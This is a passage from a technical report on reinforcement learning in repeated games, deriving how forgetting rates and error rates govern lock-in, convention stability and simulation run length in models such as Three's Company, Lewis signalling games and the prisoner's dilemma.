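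With logit errors, the minimum chance of playing the unused action is above zero, but it can be extremely small. With b = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, too small for any simulation to show the player switching. To match the minimum chance that ε = 0.01 gives, b would have to be about 0.053. Changing δ then also changes the amount of error, so it is hard to study the two separately. Logit errors also become rarer as the gap between the weights widens, so Bergin and Lipman's warning about unequal error rates applies to them.

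### Options that pay the same

The minimum ε needed to prevent near lock-in depends on δ. The derivation below is not in any of the papers cited here. It uses the standard diffusion approximation, which replaces many small random steps with a continuous process.

Suppose that two actions, A and B, always pay 1 and that the player's total weight has reached its steady level. Let p be the share of it on A. Each round multiplies p by 1 − δ, then adds δ if the player chose A. The probability of choosing A is

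q = (1 − ε) · p + ε/2

so the mean change in p is

δ · (q − p) = δε · (1/2 − p)

The variance of the change is δ² · q(1 − q), or about δ² · p(1 − p) when ε is small. Errors pull p towards one half, while the luck of each choice pushes it around. For a diffusion with mean change m(p) and variance v(p), the long-run density is proportional to (1/v) · exp(∫ 2m/v dp). Here 2m/v is (ε/δ) · (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)), whose integral is (ε/δ) · ln[p(1 − p)]. The density of p is therefore proportional to

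[p(1 − p)]^(ε/δ − 1)

When ε is below δ, the exponent is negative and the density is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the player is nearly locked in most of the time. When ε is above δ, the density peaks at one half. When ε equals δ, the density is flat, so every mixture is equally likely.

| ε/δ | ε if δ = 0.01 | Share of time with over 90% of the weight on one action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 81% |
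| 0.5 | 0.005 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | under 0.001% |

Skyrms and Pemantle remark that if the discount rate is much smaller than the noise, the noise eliminates any effect of discounting. The density is consistent with this for options with equal payoffs, and it shows how gradually the effect disappears.

A player with ε well below δ still switches occasionally. An error gives the unused action a share δ of the weight. If the player makes no further errors, the expected value of that share stays at δ until one action has all the weight, so the unused action takes over with probability δ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the player tries the unused action by mistake about once in 2,000 rounds, and one in 100 of these errors leads to a switch. The player therefore switches about once in 200,000 rounds, and a much shorter run would look like permanent lock-in.

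At the other extreme, nothing is forgotten (δ = 0). Skyrms and Pemantle show that if everyone is also equally pleasant to visit, any positive error rate makes uniform visiting the only stable outcome, instead of the random preferences that Pólya's urn produces. They conclude that a modeller has to ask whether noise is natural and realistic in each case.

In practice, small errors take a very long time to have this effect. With δ = 0, the total weight grows by 1 each round, so the average distance of p from one half shrinks in proportion to t^(−ε). At ε = 0.01, it falls by about 7% between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Almost any simulation would still show the preferences that players formed by chance at the start.

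The threshold also rises with the number of options. By the same derivation, with n equally paid options, the density of each option's share is highest at zero until ε reaches nδ/2. For a player choosing among 19 hosts, the threshold is 9.5δ. At δ = ε = 0.01, two random draws from the player's weights would pick the same host about 37% of the time, versus 5% if the weights were equal. An error rate high enough to keep a player's actions mixed may therefore leave that player visiting only a few hosts.

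The approximation needs a small δ and a small ε, and it breaks down when p is within about δ of 0 or 1, where a single choice can cover the whole remaining distance. The variance of p provides a check. When the total weight is steady, it is exactly 1/(4 + 8(1 − δ)ε/δ), and the approximate density gives the same formula without the factor 1 − δ. At δ = ε = 0.01, the exact variance is 0.0839 and the approximation is 0.0833, but at δ = ε = 0.5 the exact variance is 0.125, 50% larger than the approximation. The derivation also assumes that the payoff never depends on anyone else's choice, which is rarely true in a game.

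### Options that payoffs keep apart

In pure coordination, players receive a payoff only when their actions match, so errors break down conventions much less easily. The next derivation, also new in this report, follows the average dynamics, which replace each random change in the weights with its expected value.

Suppose everyone puts the same share p of their weight on A, and so plays A with probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε/2. A player earns 1 from A only if the partner plays A too, which happens with probability q². The corresponding probability for B is (1 − q)². The weights are steady when their shares match the shares of payoff they receive:

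p = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

One solution is p = 1/2, where nobody has a convention. If ε is below 1/2, there are two more, one for each convention:

p = 1/2 ± √(1 − 2ε) / (2(1 − ε))

The corresponding choice probability is q = 1/2 ± √(1 − 2ε)/2. The table gives the values for the convention of playing A.

| ε | Share of weight on A | Probability of playing A | Encounters in which players match |
|---|---|---|---|
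| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.995 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.947 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.873 | 0.724 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The limit of 1/2 comes from two opposing effects on a small lean towards A. If p is slightly above 1/2, errors shrink the lean to 1 − ε times its size when weights turn into choices. Payoffs then double it, because the player and the partner both lean the same way. The lean grows if 2(1 − ε) > 1, which means ε < 1/2, and the average dynamics then move away from the even mixture and towards a convention.

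At δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, players in a coordination game keep 99.7% of their weight on the convention, whereas a player whose two actions always yield a payoff of 1 almost never has as much as 90% of the weight on either action.

The difference comes from the further choices that a single error leads to. When a player who has settled on an action with payoff 1 mistakenly chooses one with payoff r, the mistake adds weight r to that action. If δ is small, this weight leads on average to r further choices of the action before it fades. Each of those leads to r more, so one mistake accounts for 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), choices in total.

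In pure coordination, a lone mistake earns nothing, so r = 0 and the mistake doesn't lead to others. If r = 0.75, each mistake leads to four inferior choices, including the mistake itself, so with ε = 0.01 the player uses the inferior action about 2% of the time instead of 0.5%. If r = 1, the sum is infinite, which is why errors can erase a preference between equally good options. Small errors barely affect a pattern when deviating from it earns much less.

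By the same reasoning, errors can move a player who has locked in to the worse action to the better one. If the worse action pays 0.75 and playing the better one by mistake earns 1, each mistake leads on average to 4/3 further choices of the better action, which for small δ takes over after about 45% of such mistakes. With equal payoffs and δ = 0.01, the figure was 1%.

In the stag hunt, when only one player makes a mistake, that player gets 0.75 if they were hunting stag and nothing if they were hunting hare. Errors therefore disturb stag hunting more than hare hunting, although stag hunting has the higher payoff.

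Xu and Yun (2019), in *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, prove a related result for a single learner whose options pay at different rates. Their learner gives every option a minimum weight instead of making random errors. In one example, four options pay at rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the minimum is 0.5 on the same scale. If memories last long and the learner chooses often relative to how fast it forgets, it picks the best option 81% of the time and each of the others 6%. Raising the second-best rate from 6 to 7.9 would not change these figures.

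Above a minimum weight of 2, however, the learner picks all four options equally often, because when it spreads its choices evenly, even the best option does not earn a weight above the minimum. The learner also does much worse if it rarely makes a new choice. With the original minimum of 0.5, it then picks the best option only about 37% of the time, because by the next choice it has forgotten everything except its latest option.

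*Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) connects average dynamics of this kind to the random play of individuals. Players in its model adjust their choice probabilities directly, with a constant pull towards a fixed mixture, much as errors pull play towards one half. The paper proves that a deterministic equation approximates this process. The equation's resting points are generally near Nash equilibria rather than exactly at them, and at these points no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. This supports using average dynamics with errors, but not the values in the table, which come from a different learning rule.

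Average dynamics also leave out chance. Under the coordination formula, each convention lasts forever when ε is below 1/2, but the real process is ergodic and eventually moves from one convention to the other. By symmetry, it spends half its time near each in the very long run. In *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, Pemantle and Skyrms prove for a broad class of processes with forgetting that the expected time to leave the neighbourhood of a resting point like these conventions grows at least exponentially in 1/δ. Conventions should therefore last a very long time when δ is small, but the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds for a particular game.

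When δ is large, a few lucky or unlucky rounds can overturn a convention that would be permanent under the average dynamics. Some experimental estimates of forgetting are as high as 0.5, well outside the range where either derivation is accurate. At such rates, a modeller should use simulations, not the formulas, to measure how often play switches.

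## Deciding how long to run the model

A simulation can show how often play switches between patterns only if it runs long enough for some switches to happen. A run can also be too short to show lock-in. Pemantle and Skyrms proved that in one of their models the players always end up in small closed cliques if they forget at all. Yet with a discount rate of 0.2, no cliques formed in any of their 1,000 runs of a million steps each.

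### Three's Company

In this model, which they call Three's Company, every meeting gives everyone the same payoff, so players have nothing to learn except whom to meet. In each round, every player picks two others to form a trio. Each pair of players has one weight, which starts at 1. The chance that a player picks a given two partners is proportional to the product of the player's weights with each of them. At the end of the round, every pair's weight shrinks by a fraction δ and then grows by 1 for each trio that included the pair. The players make no errors. (The formula that Pemantle and Skyrms print multiplies all three pair weights in a trio, but their description in words and their later calculations use only the chooser's two.)

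The theorem covers any δ between 0 and 1 and any population of six or more. With probability 1, the population divides into groups of three, four or five, and from some point on nobody picks anyone outside their own group. Every such division has some chance of occurring, though six players can only divide into two groups of three.

The proof extends the argument for lock-in by a single player. After a round in which nobody picks across two groups, there is a positive chance that nobody ever will again. A connected group of six or more always has some chance of dividing within a fixed number of rounds, so it is certain to divide eventually. A group of five or fewer can't divide, because each part would need at least three players to form a trio.

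In simulations with six players and a million steps, all 1,000 trials split at δ = 0.5, 994 did at δ = 0.4, and only 13 did at δ = 0.3. None split at δ = 0.2, and all six players remained well connected. Skyrms and Pemantle point out that this entire change happens within the range of forgetting rates that experimenters have reported for people.

### Random steps against a steady pull

The theorem gives no bound on how long the model takes to reach its limit. In a companion paper, Pemantle and Skyrms prove that for each population size there is a constant c > 0 such that, with at least some fixed probability, everyone still plays with everyone else after exp(c/δ) rounds. They wanted to explain why their simulations had contradicted an easily proved limit theorem, and they found that the runs had been far too short.

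The wait is long because the average dynamics pull the players back towards an even mixture, in which all pairs have equal weight. A calculation for six players, which is not in either paper, shows how strong the pull is. If the players are split into two groups of three, with weight a on each pair within a group and weight b on each pair across groups, then the pairs within groups hold 2a/(2a + 3b) of the total weight and receive, on average, (a + b)²/(a² + 6ab + 3b²) of the next round's payoffs.

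If a is four times b, the pairs within groups hold 73% of the weight but receive only 58% of the payoffs, so the imbalance tends to shrink. Even if a is 100 times b, they hold 98.5% of the weight and receive 96.2% of the payoffs. This happens mainly because a trio with members from both groups always adds weight to two cross-group pairs and only one pair within a group.

The players therefore split only if, by chance, they neglect the cross-group pairs for long enough that those weights fade. When δ is small, the weights fade more slowly, so the neglect has to last longer.

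Pemantle and Skyrms saw no way to calculate c for this game, but they found the exact growth rate for a simpler process with only one dimension. A share w moves between 0 and 1 in random steps whose size is proportional to δ. On average the steps lead back towards 1/2, though some always go the other way. If T is the time the share takes to get close to 0 or 1, then as δ goes to zero,

δ · ln E[T] → C

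where C is a positive constant. To get from the middle to an edge, the share has to cover a fixed distance against the pull. Because each step is proportional to δ, this takes a number of unlikely steps proportional to 1/δ. The chance of success in one attempt is roughly a product of that many factors below 1, or exp(−C/δ), so the share needs about exp(C/δ) attempts.

C depends on how unlikely progress is at each w between 0 and 1/2. Let δ · Y be a step from w, and let λ(w) be the positive number for which E[exp(−λ(w) · Y)] = 1. Then C is the integral of λ(w) from 0 to 1/2.

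For example, suppose an urn contains red and blue balls whose weights fade at rate δ. In each round, someone draws three balls with replacement, then adds one ball of whichever colour came up less often, or of the drawn colour if all three match. This favours the rarer colour, so the red share tends to return to 1/2. Here C is about 0.84, so exp(C/δ) is about 4,500 at δ = 0.1 and about 20 million at δ = 0.05.

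The diffusion approximation, which worked well for a player whose options pay equally, is inaccurate here. It gives C as about 0.60, which makes the predicted wait at δ = 0.05 more than 100 times too short. The approximation uses only the mean and variance of the steps, but Pemantle and Skyrms point out that C depends on finer details of the steps' distribution.

Other processes with small constant steps have the same property. Marmet (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size*, studied populations of size N in which a strategy that dies out never returns. Some strategy is certain to die out eventually, but if the average dynamics have an attractor at which all the strategies survive, the expected time until one dies out grows at least exponentially in N. Each step is of order 1/N, so 1/N corresponds to δ.

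### Rough waiting times for six players

If the waiting time is exp(c/δ), halving δ squares the waiting time, because exp(2c/δ) is the square of exp(c/δ). A wait of a thousand steps becomes a million steps. If the waiting time is instead K · exp(c/δ) for some constant K, halving δ squares the waiting time and divides the result by K.

Pemantle and Skyrms report two times from a related game that allow a rough estimate of c. In that game, six stag hunters soon pick only each other and then behave like six players of Three's Company. Cliques took about 100,000 steps to form reliably at δ = 0.5 and about 1,000,000 at δ = 0.4. Without a constant factor, these times give c = 5.8 and c = 5.5, so 5.6 is a reasonable compromise. With a constant factor K, both times fit exactly at K = 10 and c = 4.6.

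| δ | Reported steps | exp(5.6/δ) | 10 · exp(4.6/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 73,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 1.2 million | 1 million |
| 0.3 | – | 130 million | 46 million |
| 0.2 | – | 1.4 trillion | 100 billion |

These extrapolations are only an illustration. They are based on two round numbers, and the theorems describe what happens as δ becomes small, but 0.4 and 0.5 are not small values.

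The trial counts are a partial check. *Metastability of hard-core dynamics on bipartite graphs* (2017) explains why waiting times of this kind are roughly exponential. The process nearly always returns to its usual state before it escapes, and starts afresh each time, so escaping takes many attempts, each with a small chance of success. Marmet's paper gives an exact version for processes that have already settled into their usual fluctuations, whose chance of absorption is the same in every round.

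If six players at δ = 0.3 have the same small chance of splitting in every round, 13 splits in 1,000 runs of a million steps imply a mean wait of about 76 million steps. With only 13 splits, the true mean could easily be anywhere from 45 to 145 million. At δ = 0.4, 994 splits imply a mean of about 200,000 steps, so the "reliable" time of a million steps is about five times the mean. The same multiple at δ = 0.3 gives a reliable time of 380 million steps, about three times the first extrapolation in the table and eight times the second.

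Fitting the curve to the two trial counts instead gives a c of about 7.2 and a reliable time of about 60 trillion steps at δ = 0.2. The estimates for δ = 0.2 range from 100 billion to 60 trillion steps. A computer running a million steps a second would need between a day and two years. At δ = 0.1, it would need about 30 million years even by the lowest estimate.

### Slow escape from unstable states

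Players can spend a long time near a state even when the average dynamics push them away from it, but this is unusual when the steps have a constant size. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated two hawk–dove players who updated their weights after every N rounds, so that a larger N meant less noise. The mixed equilibrium was unstable, and the time the players took to leave it grew only with the logarithm of N. In a single evolving population, the same equilibrium was stable and the time to leave it grew exponentially.

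Without forgetting, however, the steps shrink as the total weight grows, and the model can take much longer to leave an unstable state. Skyrms and Pemantle found an example with three people, A, B and C. Each visits one of the other two every round, and both visitor and host receive 1. In the limit, the two people in any pair visit each other equally often, which with three people is possible only if everyone divides their visits evenly. But in some simulations B and C seemed always to visit A. One such pattern, called "Ms. Popular", lasted for 5,000,000 rounds.

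The delay follows from the average dynamics. Near this pattern, B's visits and half of A's add 1.5 to the weight between A and B each round, so after t rounds that weight is about 1.5t. If the weight between B and C is a small number s, B and C each visit the other with probability s/(1.5t), which adds 4s/(3t) to s per round on average. So s grows like t^(4/3), and B's chance of visiting C grows like t^(1/3). If that chance is 1% at round 1,000, it reaches about 10% only at round 1,000,000.

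The calculation agrees with an estimate in the 2000 paper by Skyrms and Pemantle, that the chance of still being close to one of these unstable states falls like t^(−1/3). To cut it tenfold, a run has to be 1,000 times longer. In ten runs of 1,000 rounds, they typically saw only one or two in which everyone's visits were even to two decimal places. (The matrices printed in that paper show a different pattern, with one person ignored by the other two, which is not an equilibrium.)

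Forgetting speeds up this kind of escape. With δ = 0.01, the weight between A and B stays near 150, and the weight between B and C grows by about a third of 1% per round. The chance of a visit then rises from 1% to 10% in about 700 rounds, unless the weight between B and C fades first and the group locks in to a star centred on A. With a smaller δ, players take longer to leave both stable and unstable states. The wait grows exponentially in 1/δ for stable states, but only in proportion to 1/δ for this unstable one.

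### Checks on run length

Before a long run, a modeller can find the stable resting points of the average dynamics without forgetting. Pemantle and Skyrms recommend this because a process with a small δ behaves for a long time like one with no forgetting. If a stable resting point is not a possible lock-in state, as with the even mixture in Three's Company, the players may stay near it for far longer than any simulation lasts.

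Run length should depend on δ. Players need several times 1/δ rounds just to reach their steady weights. Izquierdo and colleagues also found, with a Bush–Mosteller rule, that fast learners soon reached their long-run behaviour, while slow learners first went through two temporary phases. Runs of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 rounds at each δ will show whether the result is still changing. A result that has stopped changing could still change later, because Pemantle and Skyrms describe the fall into a trap as abrupt. A group can look equally well connected throughout a million rounds and then split.

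Starting runs from different points helps detect this. In Three's Company, some runs could start with equal weights and others with two groups of three that have only weak ties between them. If the two sets of runs end up in the same state, the starting point probably no longer matters. If they remain different, the runs are too short to show what the process would do in the limit, although the difference may be interesting in itself. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies this situation for another learning rule. It reports regular patterns in play long before the process reaches its long-run distribution, but describing them requires some information about where play started.

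Recording when each run first locks in is also useful, as well as how many runs do. If most lock-ins happen in the first few hundred rounds, they probably result from low starting weights and shouldn't be used to estimate the wait from a settled state. This could affect the estimate of 76 million steps above, since Pemantle and Skyrms report only how many trials had split by the end.

Runs without any lock-in also provide information. At δ = 0.2, the 1,000 trials covered a billion steps in total without a split. If the chance of splitting were constant and the mean wait were 330 million steps, the chance of seeing no splits would be 5%. The trials are good evidence that the mean wait is longer than that, but they don't show whether splitting takes a billion steps on average or never happens.

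A modeller needs a threshold to record lock-in, because no finite run can show that a choice will never happen again. Izquierdo and colleagues began their study after noticing that Macy and Flache had reported lock-in rates as high as 100% in a model where every outcome still had a positive probability after any finite number of rounds. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues counted players as settled once every choice probability was within 0.00001 of 0 or 1.

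A suitable threshold depends on δ. If the chance that anyone uses a fading option in the next round is q, the chance that anyone ever uses it again is at most about q/δ, because q shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ in each round without a use. Skyrms and Pemantle rounded probabilities to two decimal places, so each of six players could have had an almost 0.5% chance of crossing between groups, or almost 3% combined. At δ = 0.4, the chance of another crossing would then be at most 7.5%, which is tolerable. At δ = 0.01, a group could appear locked in after the same rounding when it was nowhere near it.

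Errors prevent permanent lock-in, but the model can still take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the time to move between conventions in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model grows exponentially in N · ln(1/ε). In Bergin and Lipman's example with 20 players who each err 1% of the time, leaving the better convention takes eight errors in the same round, which happens about once in 90 billion rounds. A simulation may therefore stop long before it reaches the stochastically stable state, just as simulations of Three's Company at δ = 0.2 stop long before cliques form.

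A report of results should say whether each claim is about the medium run or the limit, and give the run length, δ, ε and starting weights for any claim about the medium run. For example, with δ = 0.2 and no errors, a group of six players splits into two cliques in the limit, but it stayed connected in all 1,000 runs of a million steps. Pemantle and Skyrms think the medium run matters more for empirical work because people may never observe the limit.

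## Play with fixed or random partners

Most learning models give each player a fixed or random partner, and the players learn only how to act, whereas the players in Three's Company learn only whom to meet. In some games with fixed or random partners, faster forgetting lets players abandon a poor convention, while in others it keeps their behavior from stabilizing. Small details of the learning rule can determine which happens.

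### Learning to signal

David Lewis's 1969 book on convention also introduced signalling games. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who can't see the state and has to choose an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals are free to send and have no meaning at the start.

The smallest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The players always succeed if the sender uses a different signal in each state and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. Lewis called such a pair of strategies a signalling system. This game has two equally good signalling systems.

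In reinforcement learning, the sender has a list of weights for each state, with one weight for each signal, and the receiver has a list for each signal, with one weight for each act. All weights start at 1. After a success, the sender adds 1 to the weight of the signal it used in that state, and the receiver adds 1 to the weight of the act it took after that signal. The weights don't change after a failure.

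Without forgetting or errors, players who follow this rule in the two-state game converge to a signalling system with probability 1. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, report a proof of this by Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov, later published as *Learning to signal* (2009).

The average dynamics help explain why. Suppose each player follows one of the two systems with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. They succeed through the first system with probability q² and through the second with probability (1 − q)², so the first receives a share q²/(q² + (1 − q)²) of the payoffs. The same expression appears in pure coordination, where a slight lean towards one convention grows. As in the earlier result for errors, if both players err at rate ε, with ε below 1/2, they can settle near a signalling system and succeed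 in a share 1 − ε of rounds. This calculation covers only symmetric leans, unlike the theorem, which covers the whole process.

The theorem applies only when the two states are equally likely. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always takes the act for that state succeeds in 90% of rounds. The sender then earns the same from either signal and has no incentive to use different signals for the two states.

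### Signals that cover two states

With three states, players can get stuck even when the states are equally likely. In one of Barrett and Zollman's examples, the sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 at random in state 3. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 or act 2 at random, and the other two signals with act 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other states, for an overall success rate of 2/3.

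This pattern is a Nash equilibrium called partial pooling. If the sender alone starts using signal 2 in state 2, the receiver answers with act 3 and fails every time. The players would have to change together by giving one of the two spare signals a new meaning.

Barrett and Zollman ran the basic rule, without forgetting, 1,000 times for a million plays each. It failed in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Failed runs with three states approached a success rate of about 2/3, and those with four states about 3/4. (The paper defines failure as a success rate below 80%, but the eight-state figure matches the share of runs below 87.5% in its own breakdown.)

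Punishing failure made high success rates more common. With eight states, 88.8% of runs ended with a success rate of at least 87.5% when each success added two to a weight and each failure removed one, compared with 40.6% under the basic rule. Removing weight after a failure erases some of what a player has learned, so Barrett and Zollman tested three rules that make players forget in other ways.

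### Three rules that forget

The first is the adjustable reference point model, which comes from experimental economics. Weights fade at a rate δ, as in Roth–Erev learning, but players compare each payoff with a reference point that follows their recent payoffs. A payoff below the reference point counts as a loss and reduces the weight. No weight can fall below 0.0001.

With three equally likely states and δ = 0.001, only 0.3% of runs ended with a success rate below 80%, down from 9.6%. This improvement does not come from forgetting alone, because the reference point also punishes failure. A better test of forgetting is a game in which one state occurs 80% of the time and two others 10% each, because Barrett and Zollman changed only δ there. Each row below covers 1,000 runs of a million plays.

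| δ | Mean success rate | Best run | Runs below 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.4% | 99.7% | 36.4% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% |

Raising δ from 0.001 to 0.01 eliminated the failed runs but lowered the best runs' results by about one percentage point. At δ = 0.3, no run failed, but the players did slightly worse on average than at δ = 0.001. The reference point may explain part of this decline. Players who always succeed come to expect a payoff of 1, so further successes add almost nothing to their weights, which fade until the players start using the alternatives again.

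The model also includes Roth and Erev's error term, which made signalling worse by spilling part of each reward over to other options. In the game with equally likely states, the mean success rate was 99.5% with no spillover, 96.6% when a tenth of each reward spilled over and 82.2% when a fifth did.

The second rule, smoothed reinforcement, replaces a fraction δ of the chosen option's weight with the latest payoff. The weights on other options stay the same, so this is an interference rule. Players follow the logit choice rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(λw), so a higher λ makes them more likely to choose the option with the highest weight. Each success pays 2, and the three states are equally likely. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that reached almost perfect signalling within 10,000 plays.

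| δ | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 15 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 51.1% | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Barrett and Zollman count this as another success for forgetting, but a low δ also slows learning. In 10,000 plays, a sender who chooses evenly uses each signal in each state about 1,100 times. At δ = 0.001, a weight moves only two thirds of the way to its long-run value in that many uses. Some of the runs in the top row may have needed more time, so the table doesn't show how many were stuck. At λ = 5, players choose too randomly to settle, whatever the value of δ.

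Under the third rule, win-stay/lose-randomize, players remember only their latest choice for each state and each signal. They repeat a choice that succeeded and pick at random after one that failed. Barrett and Zollman prove that such players reach a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of states with any probabilities, provided that there are equal numbers of states, signals and acts.

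The proof shows that a path to a signalling system always exists. If two states share a signal, communication fails in at least one of them, and the sender may then pick an unused signal. Once every state has its own signal, any remaining failure gives the receiver a chance to pick the right act. Each of these steps has positive probability, and players who reach a signalling system stay in it because they never fail there.

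Barrett and Zollman warn that errors can make this rule "remarkably unstable", since a single mistake counts as a failure and sets off new random choices. They give no figures, but for two equally likely states we can calculate the effect by listing all 16 combinations of strategies. One mistake leads on average to five further failures, spread over the next nine or ten rounds, before the players return to a signalling system. If a mistake occurs in 1% of rounds, they succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 99% for reinforcement learners with long memories. The instability is modest in this smallest game but probably worse with more states, because a random choice is then less often right.

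### How failure undoes a convention

Forgetting doesn't always free players from a poor convention, and it can also lock them into the worse of two actions. Partial pooling is different because it regularly produces failures. The following argument applies Roth–Erev learning with forgetting to Barrett and Zollman's three-state example, but it is not in their paper.

When the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, acts 1 and 2 are reinforced in proportion to how often the receiver uses them, so the receiver's weights on them behave like the ball counts in a Pólya urn. The receiver can keep mixing the two acts forever without forgetting, but with forgetting it eventually settles on one of them, say act 1, and the players then fail whenever state 2 occurs.

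In state 2, all of the sender's weights now fade at the same rate. The chance of trying another signal stays constant instead of shrinking, so the sender is certain to try one eventually. By the same reasoning, the receiver eventually answers it with act 2. Because the sender's old weights have almost vanished by then, this one success gives the new signal nearly all the weight, so a pattern in which one state always fails can't last forever.

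However, it can last a long time. At δ = 0.01, the receiver typically needs thousands of plays to settle on one act. Meanwhile, the sender still has some success with signal 1 in state 2, and the chance that it tries another signal there usually falls below one in a billion. In practice, players again need errors, or the minimum weight in the reference point model, to keep the alternatives in use.

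In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare always receives 0.75, so players cannot leave the hare-hunting convention this way. Forgetting can help players abandon a convention that sometimes earns nothing, but it tends to entrench one that gives a small payoff every time.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test because its only equilibrium is bad for both players. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example from Izquierdo and colleagues: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

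This time the players have an aspiration level of 2 instead of 0.5, so mutual cooperation satisfies them and mutual defection does not. The Bush–Mosteller rule first turns the payoff π into a stimulus

s = (π − A) / M

where A is the aspiration level and M is the largest distance between A and any payoff in the game, here 2. If the player chose an action with probability p, the new probability is

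p′ = p + l·s·(1 − p) if s ≥ 0, and p′ = p + l·s·p if s < 0

where l, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Because the rule moves probabilities directly, l acts much like δ in a Roth–Erev model whose total weight has become steady. A high l means that recent rounds quickly overwrite older ones.

The average dynamics have a stable resting point where both players cooperate with the same probability c. Summing the expected changes over the four outcomes gives (1 − c)² = 3c², so c = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37. Yet Izquierdo and colleagues had already proved in 2007 that the players end up cooperating with probability 1. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and once they cooperate often enough, they may never stop.

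The learning rate determines how long this takes. In 1,000 simulation runs at l = 1/2, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the runs were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds.

A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. At l = 1/2, seven rounds of mutual cooperation in a row raise both probabilities from 0.37 to above 0.9, and the chance of such a streak is about 1 in 340. At l = 1/16, it takes 59 rounds in a row, and the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁸. Less direct routes are more likely, but the players still have to move against the average dynamics, as the six players of Three's Company do when they split into cliques. Fast forgetting makes both this move and the split into cliques happen sooner.

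Errors reduce cooperation, as they did at the lower aspiration level. When both players are almost certain to cooperate and one defects by mistake, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. At l = 1/2, this one round cuts both players' probability of cooperating to about one half. At l = 1/4, the probability falls only to about three quarters, but players learn more slowly and in the simulations usually took far longer to return to near-certain cooperation. Errors therefore harm cooperation more at l = 1/4.

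Roth–Erev learners have no aspiration level, so any positive payoff makes them more likely to repeat the action that earned it. Flache and Macy (2002) treated the two rules as special cases of one model and found that both predict "stochastic collusion", in which players reach cooperation by chance and it then reinforces itself. They add that Roth and Erev's version assumes that learning slows with success.

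Without forgetting, that assumption makes cooperation unlikely to last. If the partner cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns 3c + 1. The weight on defection therefore grows faster at every c, and when the learning steps are small, chance is unlikely to reverse this.

With forgetting, two players can lock in to cooperation. Suppose both start with weights of 3 on each action and δ = 0.5, so that mutual cooperation keeps the total weight at 6. If one player always cooperates, the chance that the other never defects is about 28.9%, as in the equal-payoff example. The chance that neither ever defects is about 8%. At δ = 0.1, with the starting weights raised to 15 so that the total again stays constant, the chance that neither ever defects is less than 1 in 100,000. Players are therefore likely to lock in to cooperation from the first round only if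 they forget quickly.

Errors also undo this kind of cooperation. A mistaken defection earns 4 instead of 3, the same ratio as 1 to 0.75, so for small δ the player switches to defection after about 45% of such mistakes if the partner continues to cooperate. The partner then earns nothing by cooperating, and moves away from cooperation too after the first defection that earns it anything.

J. McKenzie Alexander's *Cheap Talk, Reinforcement Learning, and the Emergence of Cooperation* (2015) finds that costless signals lead reinforcement learners on social networks to cooperate, but only if the learners discount the past. The signals have this effect even though a player can promise to cooperate and then defect.

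This could work through lock-in, though that is not necessarily the mechanism in Alexander's model. If each player sends one of two signals and both act on the pair sent, each has separate weights for the four possible pairs. Under the assumptions above with δ = 0.5, the chance that they cooperate from the start for at least one pair is about 29%, compared with 8% without signals. They would also have to learn to send that pair. Without forgetting, defection would earn more for all four pairs, and extra signals would not help.

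Random partners can also change the outcome. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies learners who adjust their strategies step by step towards higher payoffs, and compares stable pairs with brief encounters in a population. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, brief encounters can reverse the direction of learning. Large populations can reach the best payoffs when players have some flexibility in choosing partners, so random pairing alone may not be enough to reach them. In hawk–dove, Foley and colleagues' randomly paired players split about evenly between the ownership and host–guest conventions, as the game's symmetry suggests.

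### Forgetting with a logit choice

Another group of studies uses Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction model. In the version most relevant here, forgone payoffs, meaning those that unused actions would have earned, count as much as payoffs received. Players follow the logit rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(b·w). The papers write α for the forgetting rate and β for b, and their own δ is the weight on forgone payoffs.

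Forgetting can remove a poor convention in this model even if the convention never fails. In *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022) find that players in a coordination game may always reach the better equilibrium if they forget fast enough relative to b, or if the other equilibrium is much worse.

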